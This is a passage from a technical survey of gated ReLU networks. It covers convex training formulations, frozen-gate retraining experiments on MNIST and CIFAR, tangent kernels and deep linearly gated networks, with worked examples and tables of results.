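For 1,000 points, this gives 2,000 patterns in the plane but about $5\times10^{21}$ in ten dimensions. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number by assuming sparse weights. For example, if each unit uses only two of the ten coordinates, there are 45 possible pairs with at most 2,000 patterns each, or at most 90,000 patterns in total.

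Write gate pattern $i$ as a diagonal matrix $G_i$ with one entry per training example, and let $X$ have the training inputs as its rows. The convex form of ReLU training is

$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_i G_i X (v_i - w_i) - y\Big\|^2 + \beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\| + \|w_i\|\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (2G_i - I)X v_i \ge 0, \qquad (2G_i - I)X w_i \ge 0 .$$

The vector $v_i$ contains the path values of a unit with a positive output weight, and $-w_i$ contains those of a unit with a negative output weight. The constraints make each vector consistent with its gate pattern. Its dot product with an example can't be negative if the gate is on for that example, or positive if the gate is off.

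The penalty comes from weight decay, which adds $\frac{\beta}{2}(\|u\|^2 + a^2)$ to the loss for a unit with hidden weights $u$ and output weight $a$. Rescaling the unit leaves its path values $au$ unchanged, and the penalty is smallest when the rescaling makes $\|u\| = |a|$. It then equals $\beta\|au\|$, which depends only on the path values.

Pilanci and Ergen proved that this problem has the same minimum as ordinary training with weight decay, provided that the network has enough hidden units ($m+1$ are always sufficient). Because the problem is convex, it has no local minima worse than the global minimum, unlike the original. On a dataset of five points, SGD got stuck at worse solutions when the network had few units, and more runs reached the optimum as the number of units grew.

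One pair of vectors per gate pattern is enough. If two units have the same gate pattern and the same sign of output weight, a single unit with the sum of their vectors can replace them. The sum satisfies the constraints, leaves the training outputs unchanged and can't increase the penalty. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) extends the method to a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input and allows the same gate pattern to appear more than once.

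Because the full list is usually too long, most applications sample patterns by drawing random gate vectors. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) does this for preference learning. Sampling finds the true optimum if the sample contains the gate patterns of an optimal network, so the choice of patterns matters. In a small test on 106 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, Pilanci and Ergen took patterns from a network after SGD training and added some random ones. This gave lower loss and higher test accuracy than patterns from the network before training. The added random patterns confound the comparison, but the result suggests that training had improved the gates.

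### The constraints on a two-point dataset

Two training inputs, $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (1,1)$, have four possible gate patterns. The table gives the constraint each pattern puts on a ReLU unit's vector $v = (p,q)$ and the share of directions in the plane that satisfy it.

| Gates at $x_1, x_2$ | Constraint on $v = (p,q)$ | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $p \ge 0,\ p+q \ge 0$ | 3/8 |
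| 10 | $p \ge 0,\ p+q \le 0$ | 1/8 |
| 01 | $p \le 0,\ p+q \ge 0$ | 1/8 |
| 00 | $p \le 0,\ p+q \le 0$ | 3/8 |

Let the labels be 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A GaLU with gate pattern 10 needs only $v\cdot x_1 = 1$, because its gate is closed at $x_2$. The shortest such vector is $(1,0)$, with length 1. A ReLU unit can't use this vector, since $(1,0)\cdot x_2 = 1$ would open the gate at $x_2$. Its weights $(p,q)$ must also satisfy $p + q \le 0$, and the shortest vector that does is $(1,-1)$, with length $\sqrt2$. No combination of several ReLU units fits the labels with a smaller total length.

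The two solutions also differ between the training points. On the line from $x_1$ to $x_2$, where $x = (1,t)$, the ReLU output is $1-t$. The GaLU's output depends on its gate vector, but the training problem determines only that vector's gate pattern. The gate vectors $(1,-2)$ and $(1,-10)$ give the same training loss. With the first, the output is 1 up to $t = 0.5$ and then drops to 0. With the second, it drops at $t = 0.1$. A ReLU's output can't jump like this, because its value vector also sets its gate boundary, where its pre-activation is zero.

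### Removing the constraints

Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) call the GaLU a gated ReLU in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They show that the convex form of its training problem is the one above without the constraints, so each gate pattern needs only one vector, which can point in any direction.

Without weight decay, a suitable list of gate patterns gives both models the same minimum training loss. The reason is that a pair of ReLU units can imitate a gated unit on the training data. Let $z$ be the gated unit's value vector, and $g$ a vector that satisfies all the constraints of its gate pattern with room to spare. Then

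$$z = (z + tg) - tg,$$

and for large enough $t$ both $z + tg$ and $tg$ satisfy the constraints. One becomes a ReLU unit with a positive output weight and the other a unit with a negative one. Some gate patterns leave no room to spare, but Mishkin and colleagues proved that we can drop these without raising the minimum.

With weight decay, the constraints can increase the penalty, because the lengths of the two new vectors add up to at least the length of $z$. In the two-point example, the shortest way to split $(1,0)$ is $(1,-1) - (0,-1)$, with a total length of $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. Mishkin and colleagues state a limit of twice the original length for linearly independent inputs, but this example exceeds it, so the limit can't hold in general. They also show that no fixed factor works for all datasets. With many more examples than dimensions, the constraints can leave only a narrow cone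 of directions, and $t$ must then be very large.

The price of the constraints doesn't predict which model classifies new examples better. Mishkin and colleagues trained both on 20 small datasets from the UCI repository, using their convex solvers and two ordinary gradient methods, Adam and SGD. Counting the datasets on which each model had the higher median test accuracy gives:

| Training method | ReLU higher | Gated ReLU higher | Equal |
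|---|---|---|---|
| Convex solvers | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Adam | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| SGD | 15 | 5 | 0 |

With the convex solvers, both models combine gate patterns from a list fixed in advance, and neither has a clear advantage. With Adam and SGD, only the ReLU network can change its gates during training, and it does better on most datasets. The shared vector may help mainly because it lets gradient descent change the gates.

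### When gate and value vectors nearly agree

Between a ReLU and a GaLU with an unrelated random gate, there are units whose two vectors point in similar directions. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, calculated how far such a unit is from a ReLU. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed, the value vector has length 1 and its angle to the gate vector is $\alpha$. The unit differs from a ReLU with the same value vector only if the gate disagrees with the sign of $v\cdot x$. Those inputs form two wedges of angle $\alpha$, and for small $\alpha$ the product $v\cdot x$ is small there too. The mean squared difference is

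$$\frac{\alpha - \sin\alpha\cos\alpha}{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha^3}{3\pi}.$$

Relative to the ReLU's own mean squared output of $\frac12$, the difference is 0.2% at 10°, 6% at 30° and 100% at 90°.

Zheng uses separate gate and value weights to learn an unknown ReLU network from data. The algorithm first estimates the directions of the hidden weight vectors and uses the estimates as gate vectors. It then fits the value vectors by solving a convex problem that restricts each one to a narrow cone around its gate vector. Finally, it replaces each gated unit with a ReLU whose weight vector is the unit's value vector. The running time is polynomial in the input dimension, the width and the inverse of the permitted error. The guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer, no biases and positive output weights, on normally distributed inputs.

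### The tangent kernel as a fixed weighting of gate patterns

The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network with random gates is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each gate pattern. In the notation of the convex problem, this result of Dwaraknath and colleagues reads

$$K = \sum_i \eta_i\, G_i X X^\top G_i, \qquad \eta_i = \Pr(\text{a random gate has pattern } i).$$

A normally distributed gate vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so in the two-point example the weights are the shares in the table above. The kernel value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is their dot product, 1, times the weight of pattern 11, which gives 3/8. Gates with pattern 10 or 01 are active for only one of the two points, so they contribute nothing to this value.

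These weights do not depend on the labels, whereas optimal training under weight decay also adjusts the weights to the labels. For fixed weights that sum to 1, kernel regression penalises the vectors by $\sum_i \|v_i\|^2/\eta_i$, so a vector of a given length is penalised more when its pattern has a smaller weight. If we also choose the weights to minimise this penalty, each weight becomes proportional to the length of its vector, and the penalty becomes $(\sum_i\|v_i\|)^2$. Penalising the total length $\sum_i\|v_i\|$ instead gives the same solutions if the strength of the penalty is suitably adjusted.

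Dwaraknath and colleagues find the best weights by alternating between solving the regression with the current weights and resetting each weight according to the length of its vector.

In the two-point example, with labels 1 and 0 and a vanishing penalty, the tangent kernel's weights spread the fit over three patterns with a total length of 1.29. The optimum uses only pattern 10 and has length 1. Pattern 10 starts with 20% of the tangent kernel's weight, ignoring pattern 00, which contributes nothing. The first two rounds raise this share to 27% and then 35%, and further rounds bring it towards 100%.

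Dwaraknath and colleagues ran the method on a one-dimensional dataset of five points and compared it with a ReLU network of 100 units trained by gradient descent. The function from the learned weights matched the trained network's, while the function from the tangent kernel was smoother. On 33 small UCI datasets, the learned weights had the higher test accuracy on 19, the tangent kernel on 7, and they tied on 7. Both methods did poorly on some of these datasets. The learned weights reached 58% on "blood" and 60% on "pima", where Mishkin and colleagues had reported 80% and 75% for gated ReLU networks. The data splits may differ, but gaps of this size suggest that better tuning could change the comparison.

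## Retraining the values of a deep network under frozen gates

With one hidden layer and frozen gates, fitting the values is a regression problem. In a deeper network, each path value is a product of several weights, and no exact method for finding the best values is known. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the gates of a trained network, retrained the values from random weights, and measured how much of the accuracy came back. The results are the main evidence for their claim that almost everything a ReLU network learns is in its gates.

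### Two networks of the same shape

In a deep gated network, the gate network is an ordinary ReLU network, and $g_l(x)$ lists the gates of its layer $l$ at the input $x$. The value network receives the same input and has its own weight matrices $U_l$. With $\odot$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, it computes

$$k_0 = x, \qquad k_l = g_l(x)\odot (U_l k_{l-1}), \qquad f(x) = U_L k_{L-1}.$$

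Only $f(x)$ is used as the output. It equals the inner product of the gate network's path features and the value network's path values.

For example, let the eight-path network supply the gates, and let the value network compute

$$a_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad a_2 = x_1 + x_2, \quad b_1 = a_1 - a_2, \quad b_2 = a_1 + a_2, \quad f = b_1 + b_2,$$

with each hidden unit multiplied by its gate before the next layer uses it. At $C = (1,2)$ the gates are 10 in the first layer and 11 in the second. The first unit passes on $-1$ and the second passes on nothing, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both $-1$ and the output is $-2$. A ReLU network with these value weights would have blocked $a_1$, let $a_2$ through, and returned 3.

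The value network is affine on each activation region of the gate network. Retraining it under frozen gates therefore keeps all of a trained network's regions and replaces the affine map on each one.

### Four ways to supply the gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared four set-ups. The value network always trains.

| Gates | Gate network | Value network starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Random, independent | random weights, never trained | other random weights |
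| Random, copied | random weights, never trained | the gate network's weights |
| Learned, frozen | a trained ReLU classifier | new random weights |
| Learned jointly | random weights, trained together with the values | other random weights |

Frozen gates still differ from image to image. The gate network's weights are fixed, but the network computes a gate pattern for each image it receives, including test images.

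With copied weights, the deep gated network starts out identical to an ordinary ReLU network. The two diverge once training starts because the ReLU network's gates change with its weights, while the deep gated network's gates stay frozen.

In the joint set-up, gradient descent has to reach the gate network's weights, which 0/1 gates prevent. The value network therefore uses soft gates,

$$G(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}},$$

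with $\beta = 4$. A pre-activation of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and a pre-activation of 0.5 gives 0.88. The slope of the soft gate is $\beta\,G(1-G)$, which equals 1 at a pre-activation of 0 but only 0.07 at a pre-activation of 1, so training mostly moves gates that are close to switching. The gate network's own hidden units remain ordinary ReLUs.

The tangent kernel of the joint network is the sum of two kernels, one from the value weights and one from the gate weights. The gate kernel would be zero if the gates were hard. On 100 MNIST images, Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that the two kernels were similar in size.

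### Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST they used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 128 units. For CIFAR-10 they used four convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128 and 128 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units and the output layer. They trained a plain version of this convolutional network and a version with global pooling, which averages each channel over all positions after the convolutions. Neither used batch normalisation, dropout or skip connections. They ran SGD with the best of three constant step sizes and Adam with a single constant step size.

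Every model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, so the differences are in accuracy on new images. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between random gates and ReLU that frozen learned gates close.

| Network | Optimiser | Random gates (independent) | Learned jointly | Learned, frozen | ReLU | Gap closed |
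|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Plain convolution, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| Plain convolution, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
| Global pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| Global pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

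Random gates with copied weights gave almost the same results as independent ones, never more than half a point apart.

Learned gates beat random ones in every row, and by more than the scatter between runs. They close "almost all" of the gap in the networks with global pooling, but only about half of it in the plain network trained with SGD. Switching that network to Adam raises the share closed from 51% to 86%. The switch changes both the training that produced the gates and the training of the new values, so we can't tell which of them explains the low share under SGD. In either case, the share measures what a particular optimiser achieves with the gates, and a better optimiser for the values might close more of the gap.

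The accuracies are slightly inflated, since Lakshminarayanan and Singh took the best test accuracy reached during training for each run. They did this for all columns, so it should affect the comparison between them less.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for the claim. With random gates and trained values, the pooled network already classifies 67% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. That is 81% of the way from guessing to the ReLU network's accuracy, and on MNIST the figure is about 98%. So the experiment can at most attribute to learned gates the accuracy that random gates don't provide. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper also thought the gains looked marginal and asked what the differences in accuracy mean.

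Learning gates and values together in separate networks works about as well as a ReLU network on MNIST, but falls three to four points short on CIFAR-10. In three of the four CIFAR-10 settings, it also does worse than retraining the values under frozen learned gates, by two points or more with Adam and by four with SGD and global pooling. The gates that a ReLU network learns with shared weights are better than those that a separate gate network learns.

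### The infinite-width kernel

Arora and colleagues had left open why ordinary convolutional networks beat the infinite-width kernel on CIFAR-10. Lakshminarayanan and Singh proposed that the answer is gate learning. For global pooling and Adam, the order is:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finite network, random frozen gates | 67.1% |
| Infinite-width convolutional kernel | 77.4% |
| Finite network, learned frozen gates | 79.7% |
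| Ordinary ReLU network | 80.3% |

A finite network with random gates does worse than the kernel, so finite width alone can't explain why ordinary networks beat it. The two models that outperform the kernel both have learned gates.

The kernel's 77.4% in this comparison is for an 11-layer network, whereas the finite networks have six layers, counting the fully connected ones. Arora and colleagues' six-layer kernel reaches 76.7%, so the learned gates lead by more at equal depth. The two studies also used different training losses and measured test accuracy differently.

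The same ordering is less certain for the plain networks. Arora and colleagues' plain six-layer kernel reaches 66.0%, while frozen learned gates reach 71.4% with Adam but only 63.1% with SGD. In Arora and colleagues' experiments without pooling, the kernel also beat the finite ReLU network at three, four and six layers, even though the finite network could learn its gates. So gate learning doesn't guarantee an advantage over the kernel, and the explanation fits best in the setting Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested.

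Random gates may also give low accuracy partly because there are too few of them. When the value network starts as a copy of the gate network, it has the same gradients as an ordinary ReLU network, and so the same tangent kernel. In the infinite-width limit, the ordinary network's gates barely change during training either. A very wide random-gate network should therefore approach the kernel's accuracy, which is about ten points above what Lakshminarayanan and Singh measured with 64 to 128 channels per layer. If so, training the gates of a narrow network partly makes up for having few of them.

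### Larger networks, and a value network that never sees the image

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later repeated the frozen-gate experiment with two standard image classifiers, the 16-layer VGG-16 and the 110-layer ResNet-110, which has skip connections. They also made the task harder for the value network. In one version, its input was 1 in every coordinate, so only the gate network received the image. In another, they kept this input and also applied the layers of gates in a different order.

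| Network | Dataset | ReLU | Frozen learned gates | With constant input | Constant input, reordered gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Four convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

For the two small networks, the last column averages over all 23 possible reorderings. In VGG-16 and ResNet-110, whose layers have different widths, the order was reversed within each block of equally wide layers. In every case, the value network was trained with the gates in their new positions.

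The gap to the ReLU network nearly vanishes in the large models. But Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not report results with random gates for these models, so we can't calculate what share of the gap the learned gates close. Random gates may or may not do much worse in a network as deep as ResNet-110 than in the small networks, and how we should interpret the 93.8% depends on whether they do.

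The constant input is the most informative case because the image then affects the output only through the gates. The gates are fixed within each activation region, so the collapsed map there has slope zero and consists only of an offset. The output therefore depends on the pixels only through the jumps from one region to the next, not through the affine maps themselves. A network like this classifies 93.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

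When the gate network trained jointly with the values, accuracy was 93.0% for VGG-16 and 93.3% for ResNet-110, so the loss of accuracy from learning the gates separately is also smaller in these models. These runs used soft gates with $\beta = 10$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had tried settings of $\beta$ from 1 to 100 and found 4 to 10 suitable.

All of these replications come from the same group, and none uses a harder dataset than CIFAR-10. Nobody appears to have published the frozen-gate experiment on an ImageNet classifier or a language model.

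### What the frozen network already contains

The gate network keeps its trained weights and uses all of them, except those of the output layer, to compute the gates for each new image. The gates of its third layer, for example, depend on the second layer's outputs, which depend on the values in that layer as well as its gates.

Retraining also fits the new values to the same labels as the old ones. Without training, a value network with random weights would produce useless output however good the gates were. The experiment shows that, given the gates, the training set is enough to find good values again. The original values may still have contained a great deal of information that can be learned again from the labels.

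If we erase the final layer of an ordinary network and retrain it on the same labels, we can usually get the accuracy back. This tells us that the layers below have arranged the images in a way that makes the rest of the task easy, but it doesn't mean that the erased layer contributed nothing. The frozen-gate result similarly supports the claim that the gates make the values easy to relearn.

Random gates already contain almost all the information, in the literal sense, about which image they came from. If two images are 30° apart, a random first-layer gate is on for both or off for both with probability $5/6$. The chance that 128 such gates all agree is $(5/6)^{128}$, or less than one in ten billion. In principle, a gate pattern that identifies the image also determines its label. Learned gates must therefore be better because of how they arrange the images, for instance by giving images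 of the same class more shared paths, which the neural path kernel measures. Gates taken from earlier stages of training give lower accuracy, which fits this reading.

A stricter test would retrain the values on fewer labels than were used to train the gates. If the gates contain almost everything the network learned, a few labelled images per class should be enough.

### Training the gates alone

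If retrained values recover the accuracy under old gates, retrained gates might also recover it with old values. To test this, one would keep a network's trained values, restart its gates from random weights, and train only the gate network through soft gates. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Its outcome matters because the output is an inner product of path features and path values, and if retraining either one were enough to restore the accuracy, neither result would show where the learned information is.

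The closest result is in an earlier preprint. *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) reports 56% test accuracy from tuning only the gates of a network with soft gates. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a version of MNIST with just the digits 4 and 7. The 56% presumably refers to CIFAR-10, since it would be close to guessing on two digits.

In that case, gates can learn a good deal without help from the values. But 56% is below the 59% to 67% that trained values reached with random gates in the later paper. The comparison is rough because the architectures may differ, but it doesn't suggest that gates are more powerful than values when each has to learn alone.

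In the preprint, Lakshminarayanan and Singh relate their findings to Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a large random network contains a small sub-network that could learn the task almost as well by itself. Because the values can be retrained from scratch under copied gates, they conclude that "the real lottery is in the gates". The metaphor fits random gates that happen to be good, but the gates they copied had already been trained.

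### Feature learning under another name?

Another reviewer asked whether gate learning is "simply a manifestation of ordinary feature learning". Researchers commonly attribute the advantage of finite networks over the infinite-width kernel to their hidden layers adapting to the task. On this view, learned gates were bound to close the gap, and the paper had only measured a familiar effect in a new way.

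In the usual account of feature learning, the hidden layers learn features and the last layer combines them linearly. Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue in the published paper that this also describes the finite networks with random gates, whose hidden layers train like any others. Yet those networks do worse than the kernel. The successful models differ from them in having learned gates. The reviewer accepted this, and wrote after the rebuttal that the difference between finite and infinite width "cannot solely be attributed to standard feature learning".

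The result shows that training the hidden layers is not sufficient when the gates are frozen. It is less convincing as evidence that gates can be separated from features, because a learned gate in the fourth layer is a threshold applied to a combination of third-layer features. The gates of a trained network are therefore its features reduced to binary values. It may be more accurate to say that the part of feature learning that changes the gates accounts for most of the improvement over random gates, at least in the networks with global pooling.

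A third reviewer found the experimental evidence somewhat weak because it covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Experiments in 2022 partly addressed this by using larger models, but they did not use a harder dataset.

### Frozen-gate ReLU networks

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, an independent group, Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), asked which values gradient descent ends up with if the gates stay frozen and training never stops. For classification with a loss such as cross-entropy, the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly, but their direction can converge. If it does, and the loss goes to zero, the limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights while every example keeps a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the output times the correct label,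 $1$ or $-1$.

With one hidden layer, this reduces to a problem about the vector of path values $v_j$ of each unit:

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_j \|v_j\| \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad y_i \sum_j g_j(x_i)\, v_j\cdot x_i \ \ge\ 1 \quad\text{for every example } i.$$

This is the total length that weight decay penalises in the convex problems of Pilanci and Ergen, but here the effect comes from gradient descent itself, with no added penalty.

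Minimising the total length of the units' vectors tends to set some of them to zero. Take the inputs $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label $1$ and $x_2 = (1,1)$ with label $-1$, and three units with the frozen gate patterns 11, 10 and 01. The best solution gives the 10 unit the vector $(1,0)$, the 01 unit $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and the 11 unit zero, for a total length of 1.71. Fitting both labels with the 11 unit alone would require the vector $(1,-2)$, which has length 2.24. A penalty on squared lengths would have given all three units nonzero vectors. Lippl and colleagues interpret this as a preference for straight decision boundaries, since a unit with a zero vector can't put a kink in the boundary.

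They then tested how well the predicted solution describes ordinary ReLU networks. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 on MNIST, with 500 to 2,000 training images. They trained ReLU networks of 10 to 100 hidden units by gradient descent, from three random starts each, and compared every network with three classifiers that a convex solver can compute:

- the margin solution with random gates;
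- the margin solution with the gates that the ReLU network had at the end of its training;
- a linear classifier with maximum margin on the ReLU network's hidden activations.

They compared the error rates and the individual predictions. This is stricter than comparing accuracies alone, because two networks that each misclassify 10% of the images at random would disagree on 18% of them.

On this small task, learned gates gave lower error than random gates at every width, and their predictions agreed considerably better with those of the ReLU network. A convex solver found the values, so this result, unlike those on CIFAR-10, doesn't depend on how well an optimiser retrains a network.

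Lippl and colleagues describe a "nontrivial disparity" between the margin solution with learned gates and the ReLU network, which grew with the number of hidden units. The linear classifier on the hidden activations agreed with the ReLU network better than the margin solution did, and even outperformed the network. They don't find this surprising, because the classifier has far fewer free parameters. But the activations contain the learned values as well as the gates, so keeping both reproduced the network more faithfully than keeping the gates alone.

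Lippl and colleagues suggest that the disparity may arise because ReLU networks learn their gates and values together, or because real training stops long before the limit that the theorem describes. Their experiments with gated linear networks make the second explanation plausible. In these networks, each hidden unit uses one of several weight vectors depending on where the input lies, and training doesn't change which vector goes with which input. The margin solution matched or slightly beat the accuracy of gradient descent, but the two gave different predictions on more than 10% of the validation images. Because the gates are fixed, joint learning of gates and values can't have caused this difference.

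## Networks whose gates are computed linearly

In a deep gated network, the gates come from an ordinary ReLU network. We can use these gates without knowing what any of them responds to. This is hard to tell in deeper layers, because a gate in the fourth layer, for example, depends on the image through three layers of other gates. In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and Singh removed the ReLUs from the gate network and called the result a deep linearly gated network.

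### Every gate is a half-space

The value network works as before. The gate network is now a stack of matrices, and only the signs of its pre-activations $\eta_l$ reach the value network:

$$\eta_0 = x, \qquad \eta_l = W_l\,\eta_{l-1}, \qquad g_l = \mathbf{1}[\eta_l > 0].$$

The matrices multiply out to $\eta_l = V_l x$ with $V_l = W_l \cdots W_1$. Each gate, whatever its layer, depends on the sign of a single dot product with the input, so it is on in a half-space. Biases would only move the flat boundary away from the origin. A path is active where all its gates are on, so its active region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden layer. During training, soft gates replace the hard ones, so each gate opens gradually across its boundary.

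For a two-dimensional example, take the eight-path network as the gate network and leave out its ReLUs. The first layer still computes $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The second layer becomes

$$b_1 = a_1 + a_2 = 2x_1, \qquad b_2 = a_1 - 2a_2 = -x_1 + 3x_2 .$$

Let the value network receive a constant 1 instead of $x$, so there is one path for each pair of hidden units, and let the four path values be 1, 2, 3 and $-4$.

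| Path through | Active where | Directions in the plane | Path value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, b_1$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 > 0$ | −45° to 90° | 1 |
| $a_1, b_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $3x_2 > x_1$ | 18° to 135° | 2 |
| $a_2, b_1$ | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 > 0$ | −90° to 45° | 3 |
| $a_2, b_2$ | $x_1 > x_2$ and $3x_2 > x_1$ | 18° to 45° | −4 |

All four paths are active at $A = (2,1)$, so the output is 2. At $B = (4,1)$ only the two paths through $b_1$ are active, and the output is 4. On the way from $A$ to $B$, the output jumps from 2 to 4 when the gate of $b_2$ closes. Like a GaLU's output, it can jump because a gate can switch where the value it multiplies isn't zero.

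The linear gates agree with those of the original ReLU network at $A$, $B$ and $C$, but not at $(-1,2)$. There, the ReLU replaces the negative $a_2$ with 0, so $b_1$ is 1 and its gate is on. Without the ReLU, $b_1$ is $-2$ and its gate is off.

The usual abbreviation, DLGN, also stands for differentiable logic gate networks, as in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026). Those networks learn Boolean circuits and are unrelated to the ones described here.

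### The inputs that activate one path

Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, propose studying a network through the active regions of its paths, which are the sets of inputs for which each path is active. An activation region fixes every gate in the network, whereas a path's active region fixes only the gates along that path, so it is a union of activation regions. Each input lies in exactly one activation region but can lie in the active regions of many paths.

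Yadav and colleagues argue that active regions are easier to study because they are fewer and have simpler shapes. A network with five hidden layers of 16 units has about a million paths through its hidden units and $2^{80}$ conceivable activation patterns, but most of those patterns never occur. For example, if the input has two dimensions and the gates are linear with no biases, their 80 boundaries are lines through the origin, which cut the plane into at most 160 regions. The argument from shape is stronger because, with linear gates, a path's active region is convex and has at most five flat sides, one per hidden layer.

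In a ReLU network, a path's active region doesn't even have to be connected. Take a single input $x$, two first-layer units with pre-activations $p = x$ and $q = x - 2$, and a second-layer unit with

$$s = 1 - p^+ + 2q^+ .$$

The path through $p$ and $s$ is active for $x$ between 0 and 1, inactive from 1 to 3, and active again above 3. If we remove the ReLUs from the gate network, $s$ becomes $x - 3$ and the path is active only above 3.

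A tiny change in a weight can also change the region drastically. Let $p = x_1$, $q = x_2$ and $s = q^+ + \varepsilon p^+$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the path through $p$ and $s$ is active on the entire right half of the plane. For $\varepsilon = -0.01$, it is active only where $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0.01x_1$, almost exactly the upper right quarter. With linear gates, $s = x_2 + \varepsilon x_1$, and the same change in $\varepsilon$ turns the boundary by only about one degree. A linear gate's boundary can turn suddenly only if its weight vector in $V_l$ passes close to zero.

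The sudden change hardly affects the ReLU network's output, because $s$ is at most $0.01x_1$ in the lower right quarter. But the change is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a path's role from the inputs that activate it, or to follow that role through training.

### Does the value network work layer by layer?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh doubted that each layer of the value network builds more complex features from those in the layer before, as a common view of deep learning holds. They fed the network a constant 1 instead of the image and applied the layers of gates in the wrong order. Both changes had little effect with frozen gates from a trained ReLU network. In this experiment, the gates and values started from random weights and trained together.

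The network had four convolutional layers of 128 channels each, so there are 24 possible orders. Each order stayed the same throughout training and testing. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The ordinary ReLU network reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.8% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and order of the gate layers | ReLU gates, image | ReLU gates, constant 1 | Linear gates, image | Linear gates, constant 1 |
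|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original order | 77.4 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mean of 23 other orders | 77.3 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100, original order | 47.4 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-100, mean of 23 other orders | 48.4 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 48.4 |

Neither change lowers accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and several of the averages go up slightly.

The product form of the neural path kernel may explain why, since the order of the layers doesn't affect the kernel, and with a constant input the kernel still compares images by their shared gates. The theorem linking this kernel to training assumes an infinitely wide value network and fixed gates, so it doesn't guarantee the result for these networks.

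With ReLU gates, the experiment provides little information about the gate network, which still receives the image and runs its layers in their original order, so it could contain any hierarchy of features. Linear gates mostly rule this out, because every gate, from the first layer to the last, is then computed from a linear function of the image. Depth still has one effect in a convolutional network, where later gates respond to larger patches of the image.

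The value network's depth seems to matter, even if the order of its layers doesn't. Lakshminarayanan and Singh built a version of VGG-16 in which a separate linear layer computes each layer of gates directly from the image. It reached 84.9% on CIFAR-10. An average of 16 ReLU networks with one hidden layer each reached 72.2%, although their gates are also linear in the image. The averaged networks add up the effects of single gates, whereas a path through the value network depends on a combination of gates in many layers. The models also differed in training and other design choices, so depth may not account for the entire gap.

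### The cost in accuracy

For larger networks, Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that linear gates recover at least 83.5% of the ReLU network's accuracy. In the table, both separately gated models receive the constant input.

| Network | Dataset | ReLU network | Separate ReLU gates | Separate linear gates | Linear gates as a share of ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 93% |
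| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 87.8 | 93% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 84% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 86% |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 misclassifies 6.4% of the test images and its linearly gated version 13%, about twice as many, although the loss looks small as a share of accuracy. In every row, at least three quarters of the loss comes from making the gates linear, and the rest from giving gates and values separate weights. The nonlinearity inside the gate network therefore adds five to nine points of accuracy.

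Networks with linearly computed gates are still far more accurate than networks with no gates. In the 2022 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, a version of VGG-16 with no nonlinearity reached 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

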